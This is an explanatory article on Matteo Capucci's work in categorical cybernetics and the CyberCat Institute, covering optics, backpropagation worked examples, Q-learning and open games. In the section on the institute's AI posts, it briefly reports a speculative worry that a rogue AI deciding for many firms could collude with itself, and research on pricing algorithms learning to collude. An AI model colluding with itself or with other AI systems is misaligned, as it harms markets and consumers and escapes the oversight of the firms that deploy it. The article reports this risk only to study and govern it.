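# Matteo Capucci's writing on categorical cybernetics, and the CyberCat Institute

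## The CyberCat Institute, its mission and Capucci's part in it

Categorical cybernetics, or CyberCat, uses category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, to describe control, learning and strategic choice in one framework. Matteo Capucci is one of the mathematicians who developed it. The CyberCat Institute is a non-profit that came out of the same circle of researchers, many of them in Glasgow, and it runs a blog on the same ideas. Capucci's essays appeared on his own blog, and the institute's opinions are not necessarily his, although he and the institute share a subject and several collaborators.

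Capucci moved to Glasgow in 2020 to start a doctorate in the Mathematically Structured Programming (MSP) group at the University of Strathclyde. The university lists a research studentship for him from October 2020 to October 2024, and according to nLab, a wiki for category theorists, Neil Ghani supervised the doctorate. On his homepage, Capucci says he aims for a principled mathematical description of open complex systems, especially those with agency, such as players in a game, learners and reasoners. In late 2025 he was submitting his thesis and working as an independent researcher in Safeguarded AI, a British research programme. He had defended the programme that August in a comment under Baez (2025), *Safeguarded AI Meeting*. He also maintains the public archive of the Category Theory Zulip, a chat server for the field.

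### Cybernetics, categories and compositionality

Cybernetics is the study of how feedback controls complex systems. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and then measures the resulting temperature. In the slides *From categorical systems theory to categorical cybernetics*, Capucci (2022) defined cybernetic systems as "systems with control mechanisms and interactive feedback" and named control theory, game theory and learning theory as the fields that study them. A chess player also fits this definition, because the player acts, sees the opponent's reply and adjusts.

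A category consists of objects and arrows between them, where arrows that meet end to end compose into a single arrow. In a rail network, for example, the stations are objects and the journeys are arrows. A journey from Glasgow to Carlisle followed by one from Carlisle to London makes a journey from Glasgow to London. Category theorists study what follows from this kind of composition, whatever the objects are.

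A system is compositional when knowing its parts and how they join is enough to describe or analyse the whole. The duration of the London journey is compositional because it is the sum of the two legs and the wait at Carlisle. A traffic jam is a harder case, because nobody could predict it by watching one car on an empty road.

### From a network to a non-profit

The CyberCat Institute began in 2022 as a network of researchers who wanted to advance categorical cybernetics and show that it had economic uses. The network didn't have a legal body until 2024, when it acquired one in the non-profit Institute for Categorical Cybernetics. In the CyberCat Institute's May 2022 blog post *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*, the author writes as one of the institute's founders and says it was created partly because collaboration across disciplines is easier there than in a university.

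The network's first product was the Open Game Engine, software for analysing games in the economist's sense of situations in which several parties make choices that affect one another. The engine extends the programming language Haskell so that a user can build a game from smaller pieces and have a computer analyse it. The institute called the engine its "flagship open source software" on its old Projects page, which survives in a November 2024 copy by the GitHub user bmorphism, in *cybercatsup*. The page also lists two applications. With a grant from the Ethereum Foundation, the researchers were analysing the incentives that smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements on a blockchain) create for their users. They were also studying whether pricing algorithms learn to collude.

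In 2023 the members turned the engine into a company, 20squares, and money from it then helped set up the non-profit. Two more technologies reached the start-up stage in 2024: an engine for dynamic pricing, which won an international airline as a client, and a new approach to quantum cryptography, which attracted venture capital. The CyberCat Institute planned to spin off one or two technologies every year from then on.

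All of this is the institute's own account. It calls 20squares "fully operational, independent, and profitable", but publishes no figures with the claim and names neither the airline nor the investors. The lack of supporting detail matters more here than it would for most research bodies, because the members hold that for-profit spin-offs are the best way to demonstrate that their mathematics is economically feasible. A profitable company would be evidence that customers want the models, but not that they needed category theory to get models that good.

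### A change of mission

The CyberCat Institute describes itself on its "About" page as an EU-based non-profit for pure and applied research and open source software, focused primarily on machine learning and economic theory. It says it sits between a university and a start-up, and is motivated by curiosity and "urgent social need". The page is largely about restoring the older meaning of "cybernetics", the interdisciplinary study of control, from which popular use has drifted towards biotechnology.

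The CyberCat Institute's front page now carries the motto "Governance and control for the age of AI". The institute aims to develop theory and software that people can use to govern systems that learn and make decisions, for the benefit of users and humanity at large. Economic theory no longer appears in the statement, and category theory appears only in the organisation's full name. Machine learning, previously a research interest, is now presented as something that needs to be governed.

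The change most likely happened in the first half of 2026. The CyberCat Institute's list of posts still had the old site header in December 2025, as did its *Archive of category 'categorical cybernetics'* in January 2026. The new motto was up by July and was still there in August.

The CyberCat Institute's interest in AI and governance is older than the motto. Its *Archive of category 'AI safety'* has three posts, the first from December 2023. By November 2024 the institute had also helped to organise a workshop in Edinburgh on mathematics for the design of governance, with about equal numbers of social scientists and category theorists, according to the copy by bmorphism.

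### Hedges, Capucci and the authorship of the posts

Jules Hedges, a researcher in compositional game theory, wrote the 2022 post. He says he first proposed categorical cybernetics, as a field and as a term, in 2019. Capucci (2023) credits him with coining the term that year in *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics*. Hedges and Capucci moved to Glasgow at the same time, in 2020. Bruno Gavranović, another collaborator, had been working on categorical machine learning in the MSP group since 2019.

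Capucci is not known to have written any posts for the institute or held a formal role there. Neither his homepage nor his nLab entry, revised in March 2026, mentions the institute. The institute's lists of posts give titles without authors, so he could have contributed. Informal membership would leave little trace anyway, since the institute exists to support what its members call an "invisible college".

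Capucci's documented connection to the institute is through research. The old Projects page credits the institute's theoretical work to academic collaborators "based mainly at the MSP Group in Glasgow", which was Capucci's group. He wrote *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* with Gavranović, Hedges and Eigil Rischel, and a later post on the institute's blog improves a construction from that paper.

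Capucci began publishing essays a year before Hedges's post. *Open cybernetics systems I* (Capucci, 2021), published in May, aimed to tell the single story behind his first two co-authored papers. A month later, *Open cybernetic systems II* (Capucci, 2021) presented the framework as one "we have been developing at MSP". Both essays are on his personal blog. LocalCharts, a discussion site, has a companion page for each, with the opening lines, a link to the original and space for comments.

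### The case for compositional mathematics

In the 2022 post, Hedges defines cybernetics as "the control theory of complex systems" and argues that category theory brings it some generic benefits. The most important is compositionality by default, which means that a modeller builds a large model out of small ones and the mathematics defines exactly what it means to join them. Machine learning engineers also build from parts, but Hedges points out that they have no precise way of talking about it.

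A model in this form also resembles a program, since both are made of pieces that pass results to one another, and he thinks this gets the modeller halfway to a computer implementation. Finally, category theory offers a disciplined way to relate models from different fields. An economist and a control engineer may be studying the same structure under different names, and a shared language could help them notice.

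These advantages would apply to almost any use of category theory. The CyberCat Institute post also makes a more specific claim, that the mathematics of control overlaps heavily with that of learning and of strategic analysis. Hedges supports it with a list of five processes in which some information appears to flow backwards. The best known is backpropagation, the method engineers use to train neural networks. The others are value iteration (a way of planning ahead), Bayesian inference (revising beliefs in light of evidence), filtering (estimating a hidden quantity from noisy signals) and the central process of compositional game theory. One tool, the optic, describes all five. If that is right, a result about one has a fair chance of applying to the others, which is a stronger reason to use the mathematics than tidiness.

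Hedges acknowledges that cybernetics went through a hype cycle in the 1960s and 1970s, that its supporters claimed too much, and that the word has been an academic embarrassment since the field collapsed. He also asks "so what?" of his own programme, and leaves the practical answer to a later post.

*AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (2023) describes how the CyberCat Institute builds models. Economists usually write a model in mathematics first, and someone then converts it into a general-purpose language such as Fortran or Python, which is slow and easily introduces errors. The institute's modellers mostly write the model directly in code. They concede that their models are "not inherently more accurate", but estimate that they are two orders of magnitude faster and cheaper to build. They give no measurement to support the figure, so it is best read as a practitioner's estimate. Still,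 it shows that the institute's members expect to gain from drafting models quickly and then correcting them with the help of clients and data.

### The posts on AI

The same post from the CyberCat Institute is mainly about economic decisions that look independent but are secretly connected. Airlines may set fares with software from one supplier, or thousands of firms may use the same language model to make purchasing decisions, so the decision-makers in a market are partly less separate than they appear. There was some evidence for this in pricing. A widely cited 2020 paper had found that simple trial-and-error learning programs settle on prices above the level that game theory predicts for competing sellers. In the institute's own research, the effect vanished when the programs trained independently, which supports the worry about shared suppliers but also suggests a fairly simple remedy.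 The institute had no results yet for language models. It proposed simulations in the Open Game Engine, where a modeller can swap one player's method of deciding for another. It also described a more speculative danger, that a rogue AI making decisions for many firms could collude with itself.

"How to Stay Locally Safe in a Global World" is also about connected agents. The institute's version is a cross-post from the blog of Jade (2024), and the full byline is on the LocalCharts version, Master (2023). Suppose someone owns a machine that moves between states, only some of which are safe. The owner can check it by collecting its starting states and repeatedly adding every state that could come next, until no new ones appear. If all the collected states are safe, the machine will stay safe. But other people's machines can change the state of this one, and the combined machine may be too large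 to search by brute force.

Jade Master's solution uses the shape of the network. It follows every route of influence from one agent to another, records the states each route can lead to, and arranges the results in a single ordered structure, where checking one inequality answers the safety question. The theorem behind this had only a "half-completed" proof, and the approach has two other limitations. A network with loops has infinitely many routes, and Master gives no method for reducing their number. The model also makes one agent's effect on another depend on the first agent's state and an outside input, but not on the second agent's state, so it misses dangers that arise only when two agents are in a bad combination of states.

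The CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) proposes building fixed preferences into a single agent. It follows the example of geometric deep learning, in which engineers build a symmetry into a neural network so that training cannot remove it. An image network, for instance, can treat a cat in the left corner and a cat in the right corner alike, whatever pictures it learns from. Similarly, an agent with built-in preferences would act to bring about or avoid certain states of the world no matter what it learned, and its designers could prove this mathematically in advance.

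The author also raises the main objection. An agent acts on its model of the world, so built-in preferences are only as safe as that model is accurate. A robot built to avoid fires will still start some if it is wrong about what causes them. People could write the model by hand, which the author calls a "monumental task", or the agent could learn it by methods with provable accuracy, which the author prefers. Neither existed at the required scale. The post was a pitch for an unfunded project that had not yet begun its first step, a study of how preference (what actions optimise) relates to loss (the error score that training reduces).

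The CyberCat Institute did not file its 2024 post "Passive Inference is Compositional, Active Inference is Emergent" under AI safety, and the post ends with a proposal for building artificial general intelligence. Hedges evidently wrote it, since the author refers to his own earlier work in a chapter of Swan, Nivel and colleagues' *The Road to General Intelligence*, a book Hedges co-wrote, and to the idea Hedges is known for, that emergence is the opposite of compositionality.

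Passive inference means working back from an observation to its causes. If a disease causes a fever and the fever produces a thermometer reading, a doctor who sees only the reading can reason back to the fever and then to the disease. Hedges conjectured in 2019 that this stepwise reasoning gives the correct answer for the whole chain if each step starts from the right prior belief, and his collaborator Toby Smithe proved it some months later. Where exact calculation is too hard, a computer can learn an approximation for each step. The approximations still converge on the right answer if the step nearest the observation finishes learning first, and Hedges and Smithe suspect that the order does not matter.

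The two expect the guarantee to fail in active inference, where the system learns to predict and to infer at the same time. Parts that each learn sensibly could together settle on false beliefs, even in a world that never changes. This too is a conjecture. Hedges is optimistic about it. He suggests that the unpredictable interaction of the parts may be the source of intelligence and creativity, and he thinks a deep-learning version of such a system is the only plausible route to general intelligence. He adds that none of his collaborators is as optimistic. His hope is in tension with Master's post, because checking a system's safety part by part requires that the parts determine what the whole can do, and Hedges wants to build a system that "does not behave like the sum of its parts".

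## 2021: learning and feedback as two-way processes

Capucci's first essay, *Open cybernetics systems I*, is subtitled "feedback systems as optics". The mathematics is in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021), one of the two papers behind the essay, and in the slides for *Games with players* (2021), a talk he gave a month before the essay. In the slides he credits most of the ideas to "a whole group of people" at Strathclyde and says he only packaged them.

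The paper is about processes that interact in both directions with an environment and a controller. Its simplest example is one layer of a neural network. The layer exchanges numbers with the layers on either side, and a training algorithm sets its weights, the numbers that determine what the layer does.

### From lenses to optics

A lens consists of two maps. The forward map, X → Y, turns an input into an output. The backward map, X × Y′ → X′, takes the original input and a response to the output, and returns a response to the input. Suppose the forward map squares its input, so that 3 becomes 9, and the response to the output is the rate at which some loss rises with the output. If that rate is 1, the loss rises with the input at a rate of 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. Calculating this requires the original input, 3, which is why the backward map takes the input as well as the response.

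When two lenses are joined, the forward maps run from left to right and the backward maps from right to left. The second backward map needs the value that the first process passed to the second, and a lens gets it by running the first forward map again. This works if the first process squares a number, because the result is the same each time. But if the first process rolls a die, the second run can give a different roll, and the backward map then uses a different value from the one the second process received.

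An optic avoids the problem by storing what it needs. It is a triple (M, v, u), where M is the storage, or residual, and the two passes are

- v: X → M ⊗ Y
- u: M ⊗ Y′ → X′

The symbol ⊗ puts two things side by side, so the forward pass v produces a stored value and an output. The backward pass u combines the stored value with the response. In the die example, M holds the roll. Two triples count as the same optic if they differ only in where they process the stored value. For example, one might convert a temperature to Fahrenheit before storing it and the other afterwards, with no difference visible from outside. Where data can be freely copied, as with ordinary functions, optics and lenses are equivalent.

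Two optics with storage M and N compose into one with storage M ⊗ N. The composite's forward pass is X → M ⊗ Y → M ⊗ N ⊗ Z, and its backward pass is M ⊗ N ⊗ Z′ → M ⊗ Y′ → X′.

### Adding a controller

The Para construction adds parameters, which represent a controller's settings. An arrow from X to Y now consists of a parameter space P and a map P ⊗ X → Y. If the next arrow has the parameter space Q, the composite has Q ⊗ P, so it keeps both sets of parameters. In the diagrams, inputs and outputs travel horizontally and parameters enter from above. A map from some other space P′ into P is a reparametrisation, and it lets P′ control the original parameters so that, for example, one dial could set two of them at once.

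Applying Para to optics gives parametrised optics. Their forward pass is P ⊗ X → M ⊗ Y, and their backward pass is M ⊗ Y′ → P′ ⊗ X′. The backward pass sends one response, in X′, to the environment on the left and another, in P′, up to the controller. Gavranović's blog post *Towards Categorical Foundations of Learning* (2021) describes a parametrised optic as having six ports, with an input and an output on each of its left, right and top sides.

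Joining two parametrised optics combines the two rules of composition. The first layer's output feeds the second layer, and the second layer's response feeds the first. Each layer keeps its own storage and its own pair of wires to the controller:

- forward: Q ⊗ P ⊗ X → Q ⊗ M ⊗ Y → M ⊗ N ⊗ Z
- backward: M ⊗ N ⊗ Z′ → M ⊗ Q′ ⊗ Y′ → Q′ ⊗ P′ ⊗ X′

In their slides *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics*, Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues make the "central claim" that parametrised optics are the right setting for cybernetic processes. They support it with four examples that use the same diagram and differ only in what the wires carry.

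| Process | Backward wires | From the controller | To the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) | Gradients | Weights | Gradients on the weights |
| Game | Payoffs | Strategies | Individual payoffs |
| Variational inference (learning approximate beliefs from data) | Observations in, revised beliefs out | Parameters | Errors |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | Values | Policies | Value of the policy |

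This argument rests on examples, and probably has to, because no theorem can show that a setting is the right one. The authors work out two of the four examples, neural networks and games, and concede that parametrised optics have no feedback mechanism, although feedback is "central in cybernetics". A parametrised optic sends a response up to the controller, but the definition doesn't specify what the controller does with it. For games, the authors fill this gap with selection functions, which pick out the choices an agent would accept. For learning, they use gradient descent.

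### Two layers, forwards and backwards

In a simple two-layer network, for example, the first layer computes y = p·x and the second computes z = q·y. The input x is 3, the weights are p = 2 and q = 1, and the correct answer is 5. The loss, which measures the error, is ½(z − 5)².

On the forward pass, the first layer receives 3 from the left and 2 from above, and sends 6 to the right. The second layer receives that 6 from the left and 1 from above, and also outputs 6. The loss function, at the right-hand end of the diagram, takes this output, z, and sends back z − 5 = 1, the rate at which the loss rises with the output.

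On the backward pass, the second layer multiplies this 1 by its stored input, 6, and sends the result, 6, up to the controller as the gradient on q. It also multiplies the 1 by its stored weight, 1, and sends that result left. The first layer does the same with its own stored numbers, sending 3 up as the gradient on p and 2 left as the gradient on x.

| Wire | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
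| Input, from the left | x = 3 | y = 6 |
| Weight, from above | p = 2 | q = 1 |
| Output, to the right | y = 6 | z = 6 |
| Storage, from forward to backward pass | 3 and 2 | 6 and 1 |
| Response to the output, from the right | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient on the weight, upwards | 3 | 6 |
| Response to the input, to the left | 2 | 1 |

Capucci and colleagues describe a network as storing only its input. This is a slip, because the network also has to store the weight, which affects its response to the input.

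Gradient descent is also a lens, one that connects to the wires at the top. Its forward map passes the weight down unchanged. Its backward map takes the weight and its gradient and returns the weight minus α times the gradient, where α is the step size. With α = 0.01, p becomes 2 − 0.03 = 1.97 and q becomes 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. The next output is about 5.56, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.15.

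Plugging in a different lens changes a network's objective without changing the network itself. The paper uses this to describe generative adversarial networks, in which a generator makes fake images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator scores each image, giving realistic ones a low score. The generator descends the gradient of that score and the discriminator ascends it, so the same signal trains them towards opposite goals. The discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once for the fake images and once for the real ones. A reparametrisation copies a single set of weights to both places and adds up the gradients from each, so the two boxes represent one player.

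### What this adds to the chain rule

School calculus gives the same gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient on p is (z − 5)·q·x = 1 × 1 × 3 = 3. Composing the backward passes of optics applies the chain rule one layer at a time, as standard machine learning software already does. Any advantage of the categorical form must therefore come from something other than the gradients it computes.

The neural-network part of *Towards Foundations* draws on *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021), which claims three advantages for its approach: abstraction, uniformity and compositionality. Uniformity is the easiest to see in the example. The layers, the loss function, the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) are all parametric lenses, so they join in the same way. This is also true of more elaborate optimisers such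 as Momentum and Adam, which keep a record of earlier gradients.

Because the parts are uniform, rearranging them gives other kinds of learning. Ordinary training of the two-layer network doesn't use the 2 that leaves by the wire on the left. Moving gradient descent from the weights to that wire changes the input from 3 to 2.98 and leaves the weights unchanged. This is deep dreaming, in which engineers alter an image until a trained network detects a particular thing in it. The categorical diagram makes it obvious how the two methods are related, though engineers were using both before anyone drew it.

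The better argument for the framework is its abstraction. It requires only a category with a suitable notion of reverse derivative, and Boolean circuits, which work with zeros and ones, have one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so flipping one input changes the output exactly when the other input is 1. This information can serve as a gradient even though the circuit has no slopes. Paul Wilson and Fabio Zanasi, two of Cruttwell's co-authors, had already published a method for training such circuits in 2020. The framework shows that training a circuit and training a neural network are the same procedure in different categories, which the chain rule of ordinary calculus does not show.

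The authors also wrote a Python library and used it to build a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The classifier was as accurate as an equivalent model in Keras, a mainstream deep learning framework. They present this only as a check of correctness, since equal accuracy doesn't give an engineer a reason to switch from Keras.

A more practical benefit would be catching mistakes before a program runs. *Building a Neural Network from First Principles*, by the CyberCat Institute (2024), implements parametrised lenses in Idris, a programming language in which the type of an array can include its size. The example network maps two numbers to four, then those four to two. Its type lists the size of each set of weights, which together contain 22 numbers, and the compiler rejects any attempt to join layers whose sizes don't match. The programmer still has to write every backward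 pass by hand, and the network runs much more slowly than it would in NumPy, the usual Python library for arrays.

The post proposes keeping Idris for the checking and using NumPy for the arithmetic. In the sketch of that version, one operation should leave the size of an array unchanged, but its declared type lets the input and output sizes differ. The compiler would then accept the kind of mismatch it was meant to catch. The mistake is easy to fix, but it shows that the guarantee depends on someone writing the correct types.

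### Repetition and Q-learning

Training repeats a step, starting each time from the weights the previous step produced. Parametrised optics alone have no loop to pass those weights from one step to the next. Hedges added one in *Iteration with Optics*, which the CyberCat Institute posted in February 2024. Nearly every application outside game theory needs repetition, and he admits that the researchers had been handling it "only semi-formally for some time".

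In the simplest case, his construction adds an initial state and an iterator, a function that turns each response into the next state. In the two-layer network, the state is the pair of weights (p, q). Gradient descent already returns new weights, so the iterator passes them on. The first three states are (2, 1), (1.97, 0.94) and (1.954, 0.907), and their outputs are 6, 5.56 and 5.32, approaching the target of 5. Hedges treats the initial state and iterator as a kind of parameter, which lets a modeller connect a looping process to other processes before running any of them.

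He ended with a conjecture that the same method would add new starting states to any category of the relevant kind, and left it "for somebody else to prove". Hermida and Tennent had already more or less proved it. His 2025 post on dependent optics uses their theorem and identifies the iteration construction as an instance of it.

In May 2024, Riu (2024) applied the framework to Q-learning, a method of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps a table, Q, of how valuable it expects each action to be in each state. Suppose a delivery robot's table gives turning left at a junction a value of 4. The robot turns left, earns a reward of 1, and reaches a state where the best action has a value of 10. If it discounts future value by a factor of 0.9, its new estimate for turning left is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way from 4 to 10, which gives 4.6.

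In the lens, the forward map turns the table into a policy, which usually picks the action with the highest value and occasionally picks one at random. The backward map takes the table and the latest experience (state, action, reward and next state) and produces the correction. Riu also shows that the correction is a step of gradient descent on the squared difference between the old value and the new estimate, if the new estimate is held fixed. For the robot, this gives 4 − 0.1 × (4 − 10) = 4.6 again. The gradient descent form connects this method to deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network.

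The lens also helps classify algorithms. Q-learning learns from experience and from its own earlier estimates. Without the earlier estimates it becomes a one-step Monte Carlo method, and without the experience it becomes dynamic programming, a classical way of planning with a known model of the world. Riu reports no new algorithm or experiment, so this is a clearer way to organize known methods.

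Plain lenses also limit the post in two ways. First, planning in a world with random events means averaging over what might happen next, and Riu concedes in a footnote that this takes an optic. Second, a diagram that gives the state and the action separate wires no longer shows how the type of the table depends on them. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024), the paper behind the post, therefore draws the whole backward map as a single box.

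### Dependent optics

The second limit is part of a larger problem, which is that an ordinary lens or optic fixes the type of the response in advance. In many real processes, that type depends on what has happened. A customer who orders a taxi gets back a waiting time, and one who orders a meal gets back a list of missing ingredients. Dependent lenses allow this by giving each state its own set of possible responses, so they are good at describing branching, where a process can go one of two ways and continue differently in each.

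Dependent lenses can't handle random processes in full generality, and optics can't handle branching in this sense. In *Fibre optics* (2021), Braithwaite, Capucci and colleagues observed that some researchers used dependent lenses while others used optics, and they wanted a single definition, dependent optics, that would include both. It is needed most in game theory, where players both randomise and face branching choices. It would also be useful in machine learning, where training examples are usually a random sample.

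*Fibre optics* is an extended abstract from December 2021, seven months after the paper that made parametrised optics the setting for cybernetics. Its authors, including all four who wrote the earlier paper, offered a general definition, warned that it might be too general, and described the full paper as "forthcoming".

In the CyberCat Institute's *Dependent optics II*, posted in 2025, Hedges says that he, Dylan Braithwaite, Capucci, Gavranović and Rischel worked as hard as they could on dependent optics for two years. They had so many false solutions that "we solved dependent optics!" became a joke among them. When they did solve the problem, they no longer had the energy or motivation to write the paper, so they never wrote it. The solution survived in seminars and conversation, and Hedges began the posts to promote it "from folklore to merely grey literature".

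Hedges started the series with part II because he no longer knew how to explain why the problem is hard. The post rebuilds ordinary optics in a way he says generalises correctly. It begins with pairs of one-way processes, one running forward and one backward, with no storage between them. It then adds a turning point at the right-hand end for every process that could convert an output into a response, as the loss function did in the two-layer network. The smallest category containing all of these is the category of optics. Doing the same with dependent types should produce dependent optics, but Hedges left that to later posts. He estimates that checking that the construction respects parallel composition would take weeks, and calls this "a very minor part" of the remaining work.

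Part of that work is comparing the team's solution with one that Vertechi had already published in *Dependent Optics* (2022). Vertechi's definition includes both optics and a broad class of lenses. In the doctoral thesis *Markov Fibrations*, Rischel (2025) finds the definition ad hoc because simple lenses fit into it in two different ways. The more serious complaint is that Vertechi's version for processes in parallel does not include ordinary optics when the processes are random, which makes it unsuitable for game theory.

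Rischel's thesis solves the problem for Markov categories, a standard setting for random processes. The difficulty is that each dependent response belongs to a particular state. A function sends each state to a single result, so a modeller can look up the responses that go with it, but a random process has no single result to look up. Rischel's Markov fibrations track the relation that remains between random processes on states and random processes on the responses attached to them. From this he builds optics with dependent responses, and then games that combine chance with branching. The solution doesn't extend to every category in which optics make sense, because a Markov category still requires some way of copying data. Within that limit, Rischel gives a written proof of what the team had been looking for since 2021.

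## 2021 to 2023: players, equilibria and agency

Training an ordinary neural network adjusts every layer to reduce the same loss. But the players of a game want different things, and the best move for one often depends on what the others do. Game theorists therefore look for equilibria, most often Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Most game theorists describe a whole game at once, as a table of payoffs or a tree of possible moves. In *Compositional game theory* (2016), Neil Ghani, Jules Hedges, Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn instead built games out of smaller pieces. Capucci's account of agency began as a fix for problems with those pieces.

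### Open games

The pieces are open games, which receive a state of play from the left and send a move to the right. An open game then receives a payoff from the right and can pass one back to the left. In chess, each turn is an open game whose output is the next player's input. In rock paper scissors, the two open games are in parallel because neither player sees the other's move.

A piece of a game has no equilibrium by itself. A shopkeeper, for example, can't choose the best price without knowing how customers will respond. An open game therefore includes a rule that takes a context (a starting state and a payoff for every possible move) and returns the strategies that are acceptable in it. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) describes this as counterfactual reasoning about how the environment might react. When two open games join, a pair of strategies is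 an equilibrium if each is acceptable in the context the other creates. Ghani and his co-authors call it "somewhat surprising" that such a model exists, because nothing guarantees that the equilibria of a large game will follow from those of its parts.

The original open games contained decisions but no players. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) lists two weaknesses, this one and the lack of operators for choosing between games. Suppose one person makes two choices and earns 1 for choosing left twice, 2 for choosing right twice, and nothing otherwise. If the model treats the choices separately, left twice looks stable, because changing either choice alone reduces the payoff to 0. But the person could change both and earn 2. In the slides for "Games with players", Capucci says the new version finds the right Nash equilibria,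 while the old one tested only changes to one choice at a time.

### The arena and the players

The 2021 papers divide a game into an arena and a set of players. The arena contains the rules about who moves when, what they see and what they earn. It is a parametrised optic, so it has the same wires at the top as a neural network. The players connect to these wires, where gradient descent would be in a learner, and send strategies down and receive payoffs.

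A modeller can build the arena piece by piece, because each piece is only wiring. Players can't be built this way, since one player may act at several distant points of a game. The reparametrisations of the Para construction let a single player control several of the arena's wires. In the example of the two choices, one person controls both wires and can compare choosing left twice with choosing right twice.

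In a footnote, Capucci and colleagues add that whether something has agency depends on how the modeller chooses to describe it. The mathematics supports this, because a parametrised process is still an ordinary process with some of its inputs drawn at the top. An engineer can use the framework to model a thermostat either as an agent that pursues a temperature or as a switch that responds to one.

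Capucci published his second blog essay, subtitled "parametrised optics and agency", in June 2021. It seems to have been the last in the series, and he developed the account further in papers and talks.

### How players choose

A player's preferences take the form of a selection function:

ε: (X → R) → P(X)

Here X is the set of options, R is the set of possible payoffs, and P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. The input is a whole function from options to payoffs, and the output is the set of options that the player would accept. For a player who wants the highest payoff, the selection function is argmax:

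argmax(k) = {x : k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every x′ in X}

The output is a set because there may be a tie. In an example from Capucci, broccoli gets a neutral face and strawberries and cherries both get a smile, so argmax returns both fruits. Other selection functions describe other kinds of player, such as an easily satisfied one who might accept any option with a payoff of at least 2.

The Nash product combines the selection functions of several players. Suppose one player chooses x with selection function ε, the other chooses y with selection function δ, and k gives the payoffs for each pair of choices. Write k_y for the first player's payoffs when y is fixed, and k_x for the second player's when x is fixed. Then:

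(ε ⊠ δ)(k) = {(x, y) : x ∈ ε(k_y) and y ∈ δ(k_x)}

A pair of choices is in this set if each player accepts their own choice given the other's. If both players use argmax, the set contains exactly the Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without communicating. The first number in each cell below is the first player's payoff.

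| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so argmax returns {D}. If the second player defects, the first earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so argmax returns {D} again. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the second player. The only pair that both accept is (D, D), where each earns 1.

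If one agent instead makes both choices and wants the largest total, it picks (C, C), because the totals are 6 for (C, C), 5 for each mixed pair and 2 for (D, D). The arena stays the same, but the part above it changes from two copies of argmax to a single one that controls both wires and receives the sum of the payoffs.

Both answers are textbook results. Capucci and colleagues use this pair of games to show the benefit of separating decisions from the agents who make them. The older open games merged the two, so a modeller had to rebuild the game to change who made a decision. In their version, the modeller can, for example, give both moves to one firm without changing the rules of the market.

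### Putting the players inside the game

A year later, Capucci decided that this version had a "serious conceptual flaw". He set out the problem and a solution in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games* (2023), first posted in June 2022. In film studies, music is diegetic if the characters can hear it. Capucci objected that the players' reasoning was extra-diegetic, because it happened outside the system. The arena carried moves and payoffs, but the modeller had to package up the whole arena and pass it to the selection functions. In this version, agents were defined as systems that plug into the top of the arena. The selection functions were only labels on the wires there, so "open games with agency" had no agents under that definition. Capucci credits Bruno Gavranović with insisting on the point.

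The backward wires also carried too little information. A player who cooperates and receives a payoff of 3 can't tell that defecting would have given 5. In Capucci's new version, the wires carry entire payoff functions.

If a later stage of the game turns a move in X into an outcome in Y, composing with that stage turns a payoff function on Y into one on X. Suppose the second player in the prisoner's dilemma sees the first player's move and copies it. Cooperation then leads to (C, C) and defection to (D, D), so the payoff function that reaches the first player assigns 3 to C and 1 to D. The second player's feedback holds the first player's move fixed. If that move is C, copying it gives the second player 3 and defecting gives 5, so the second player has a reason to stop copying.

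Capucci calls the map that prepares each player's feedback the Nashator. It takes the current choices x̄ and ȳ and the full payoff function u, and splits u in two:

(x̄, ȳ, u) ↦ (u(−, ȳ), u(x̄, −))

The dash marks the choice that a player may vary. In the original game, where the players move at the same time, if both cooperate, each receives a function that assigns 3 to C and 5 to D, and each selection function, which is now part of a lens, returns {D}. If both defect, the function assigns 0 to C and 1 to D, and the selection functions return {D} again. The closed game therefore takes a pair of strategies and returns the best responses to it, and (D, D) is the only pair that is a best response to itself.

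Capucci proves that this holds for any game in table form, so the Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs (or longer lists) of strategies that are among their own best responses. Game theorists already define equilibria this way, and the theorem shows that the wiring reproduces their definition. Some games have no such pair. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser always wants to change strategy. Capucci suggests replacing sets of moves with probability distributions to describe games of chance, but works out only the simpler case in the paper.

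### The resemblance to backpropagation

In this form, a game has nearly the same structure as a neural network in training.

| | Game | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| The controller sets | Strategies | Weights |
| The controller receives | A payoff function | A gradient |
| Feedback travels back by | Composition with later moves | The chain rule |
| The controller responds with | A selection function | A step along the gradient |

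The resemblance is closer still if the game sends back regret, which is the payoff of each option minus the current payoff. If both players cooperate, each would then receive 0 for C and 2 for D. Like a gradient, regret shows the effect of a change but not the current payoff.

The crucial difference is that the gradients on separate weights can be added to estimate the effect of a small change to both, whereas the players' feedback can't be combined this way. In the two-layer network described earlier, the gradients on the weights were 3 and 6, so lowering both weights by 0.001 reduces the loss by about 0.003 + 0.006 = 0.009. When both players defect, each learns that switching alone would lower their payoff by 1. Switching together would raise both payoffs to 3, but neither player's feedback includes this result, and adding the two reductions wrongly suggests that switching together would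 be worse.

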